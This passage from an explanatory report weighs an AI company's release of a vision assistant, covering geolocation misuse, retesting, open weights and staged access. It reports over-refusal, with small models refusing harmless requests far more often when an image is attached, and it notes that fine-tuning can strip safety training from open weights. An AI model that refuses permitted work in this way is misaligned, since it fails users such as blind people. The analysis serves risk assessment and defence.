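| Gemma 3, 12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |

The blank image contained no information, so the models seem to have become more cautious just because a picture was present. These are small open-weight models, and a larger one may behave differently. But if the company had measured its 5% wrongful refusal rate on text alone and the true rate with photos were 15%, the broad policy would cause 1.5 million wrongful refusals a month, or about 21,000 per harm prevented.

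The company should also test the model on pictures that contain writing. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) asks models to describe images with either harmless or harmful instructions written in them, then alters the images slightly to see whether the response changes. A model that refuses to describe a photographed cake recipe would serve blind people poorly when they need text read to them.

### Setting conditions for review

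Before launch, the company writes down what will make it reconsider. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools, agent abilities or form of release. The company adds a sharp rise in complaints, the appearance of a much better free tool, and a fixed date six months away.

The company needs to test its assistant again when its tools change, because it can't safely assume how a tool such as web search will affect geolocation. Search helped GPT-5-mini find more streets in the tests by Shi and colleagues. But *Where on Earth?* (2025), which tested 13 models with and without search, found that search didn't consistently help them name the country, and GPT-4o did 13.2% worse with it. If search raised a malicious user's chance of success from 25% to 40%, the extra successes before any refusals would rise from 100 a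 month to 175.

The company also decides how fast it must act. In their example, Clymer and colleagues allow one month to fix a deployment once the estimated risk approaches the limit, a figure they call arbitrary. If the assistant's refusals stopped working, a month's delay would lead to about 70 harms under the original estimate. The company therefore prepares a switch that can, within a day, limit all location answers to the country.

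### If the company releases the weights

With open weights, a blind person could have letters read aloud on their own computer without sending pictures to a company, and a hospital could parse scans without letting them leave the building. But the company couldn't control downloaded copies by limiting volume, closing accounts or using its emergency switch.

Refusals would also weaken. Tse and colleagues point out that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that a skilled team can publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. The company should therefore assess the most dangerous version someone could make from its weights rather than the version it plans to publish.

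Suppose the same 500 malicious attempts a month move to the open model, where refusals stop 10% of them instead of 70%. The extra successes would rise from 30 to 90 a month, or from 720 to 2,160 over two years. A company that discovered its mistake after three months couldn't prevent the successes still to come.

If an existing open model already gave stalkers a 20% chance of success, the added risk would look much smaller, at 25 successes a month before any refusals. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each open release by comparing it with the previous one. This is the strongest reason to keep the fixed 5% baseline in the decision, since developers cannot withdraw the earlier models either.

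Filtering the training data becomes more attractive because its effects stay in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing harmful examples can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. That finding doesn't carry over easily to visual skills. Tse and colleagues note that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, and a user could supply a stolen payslip in this way.

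The company could also open access in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged access gives a developer time to find problems before it publishes the weights, but it still can't take them back afterward.

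The best choice is probably to keep the general assistant hosted and release a separate, small model trained only on documents. The small model would give blind users and hospitals much of the benefit and add little risk, because similar free models already exist. The company would still have to test it for geolocation and face matching, since it might have learned either skill from pictures in its training documents.

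### Signs of a poor decision

Someone who reviews a release decision can look for several warning signs:

- **The developer tested only plain requests.** A model can pass these and still fail often on adversarial ones, as OpenAI's o1 did.
- **Nobody measured over-refusal.** In a report that counts only harms, an assistant that refuses every question looks perfect.
- **There is no clear baseline.** "The model makes stalkers five times as successful" could mean 100 more victims a month or one more in ten years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.
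- **The developer relaxed a control because a rival had none.** Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overestimate a rival's model or overlook safeguards that it can't see from outside.
- **Nobody repeated the tests after the product changed.** An assessment made before the assistant could search the web, enlarge parts of a photo or call a face search service describes a different product.
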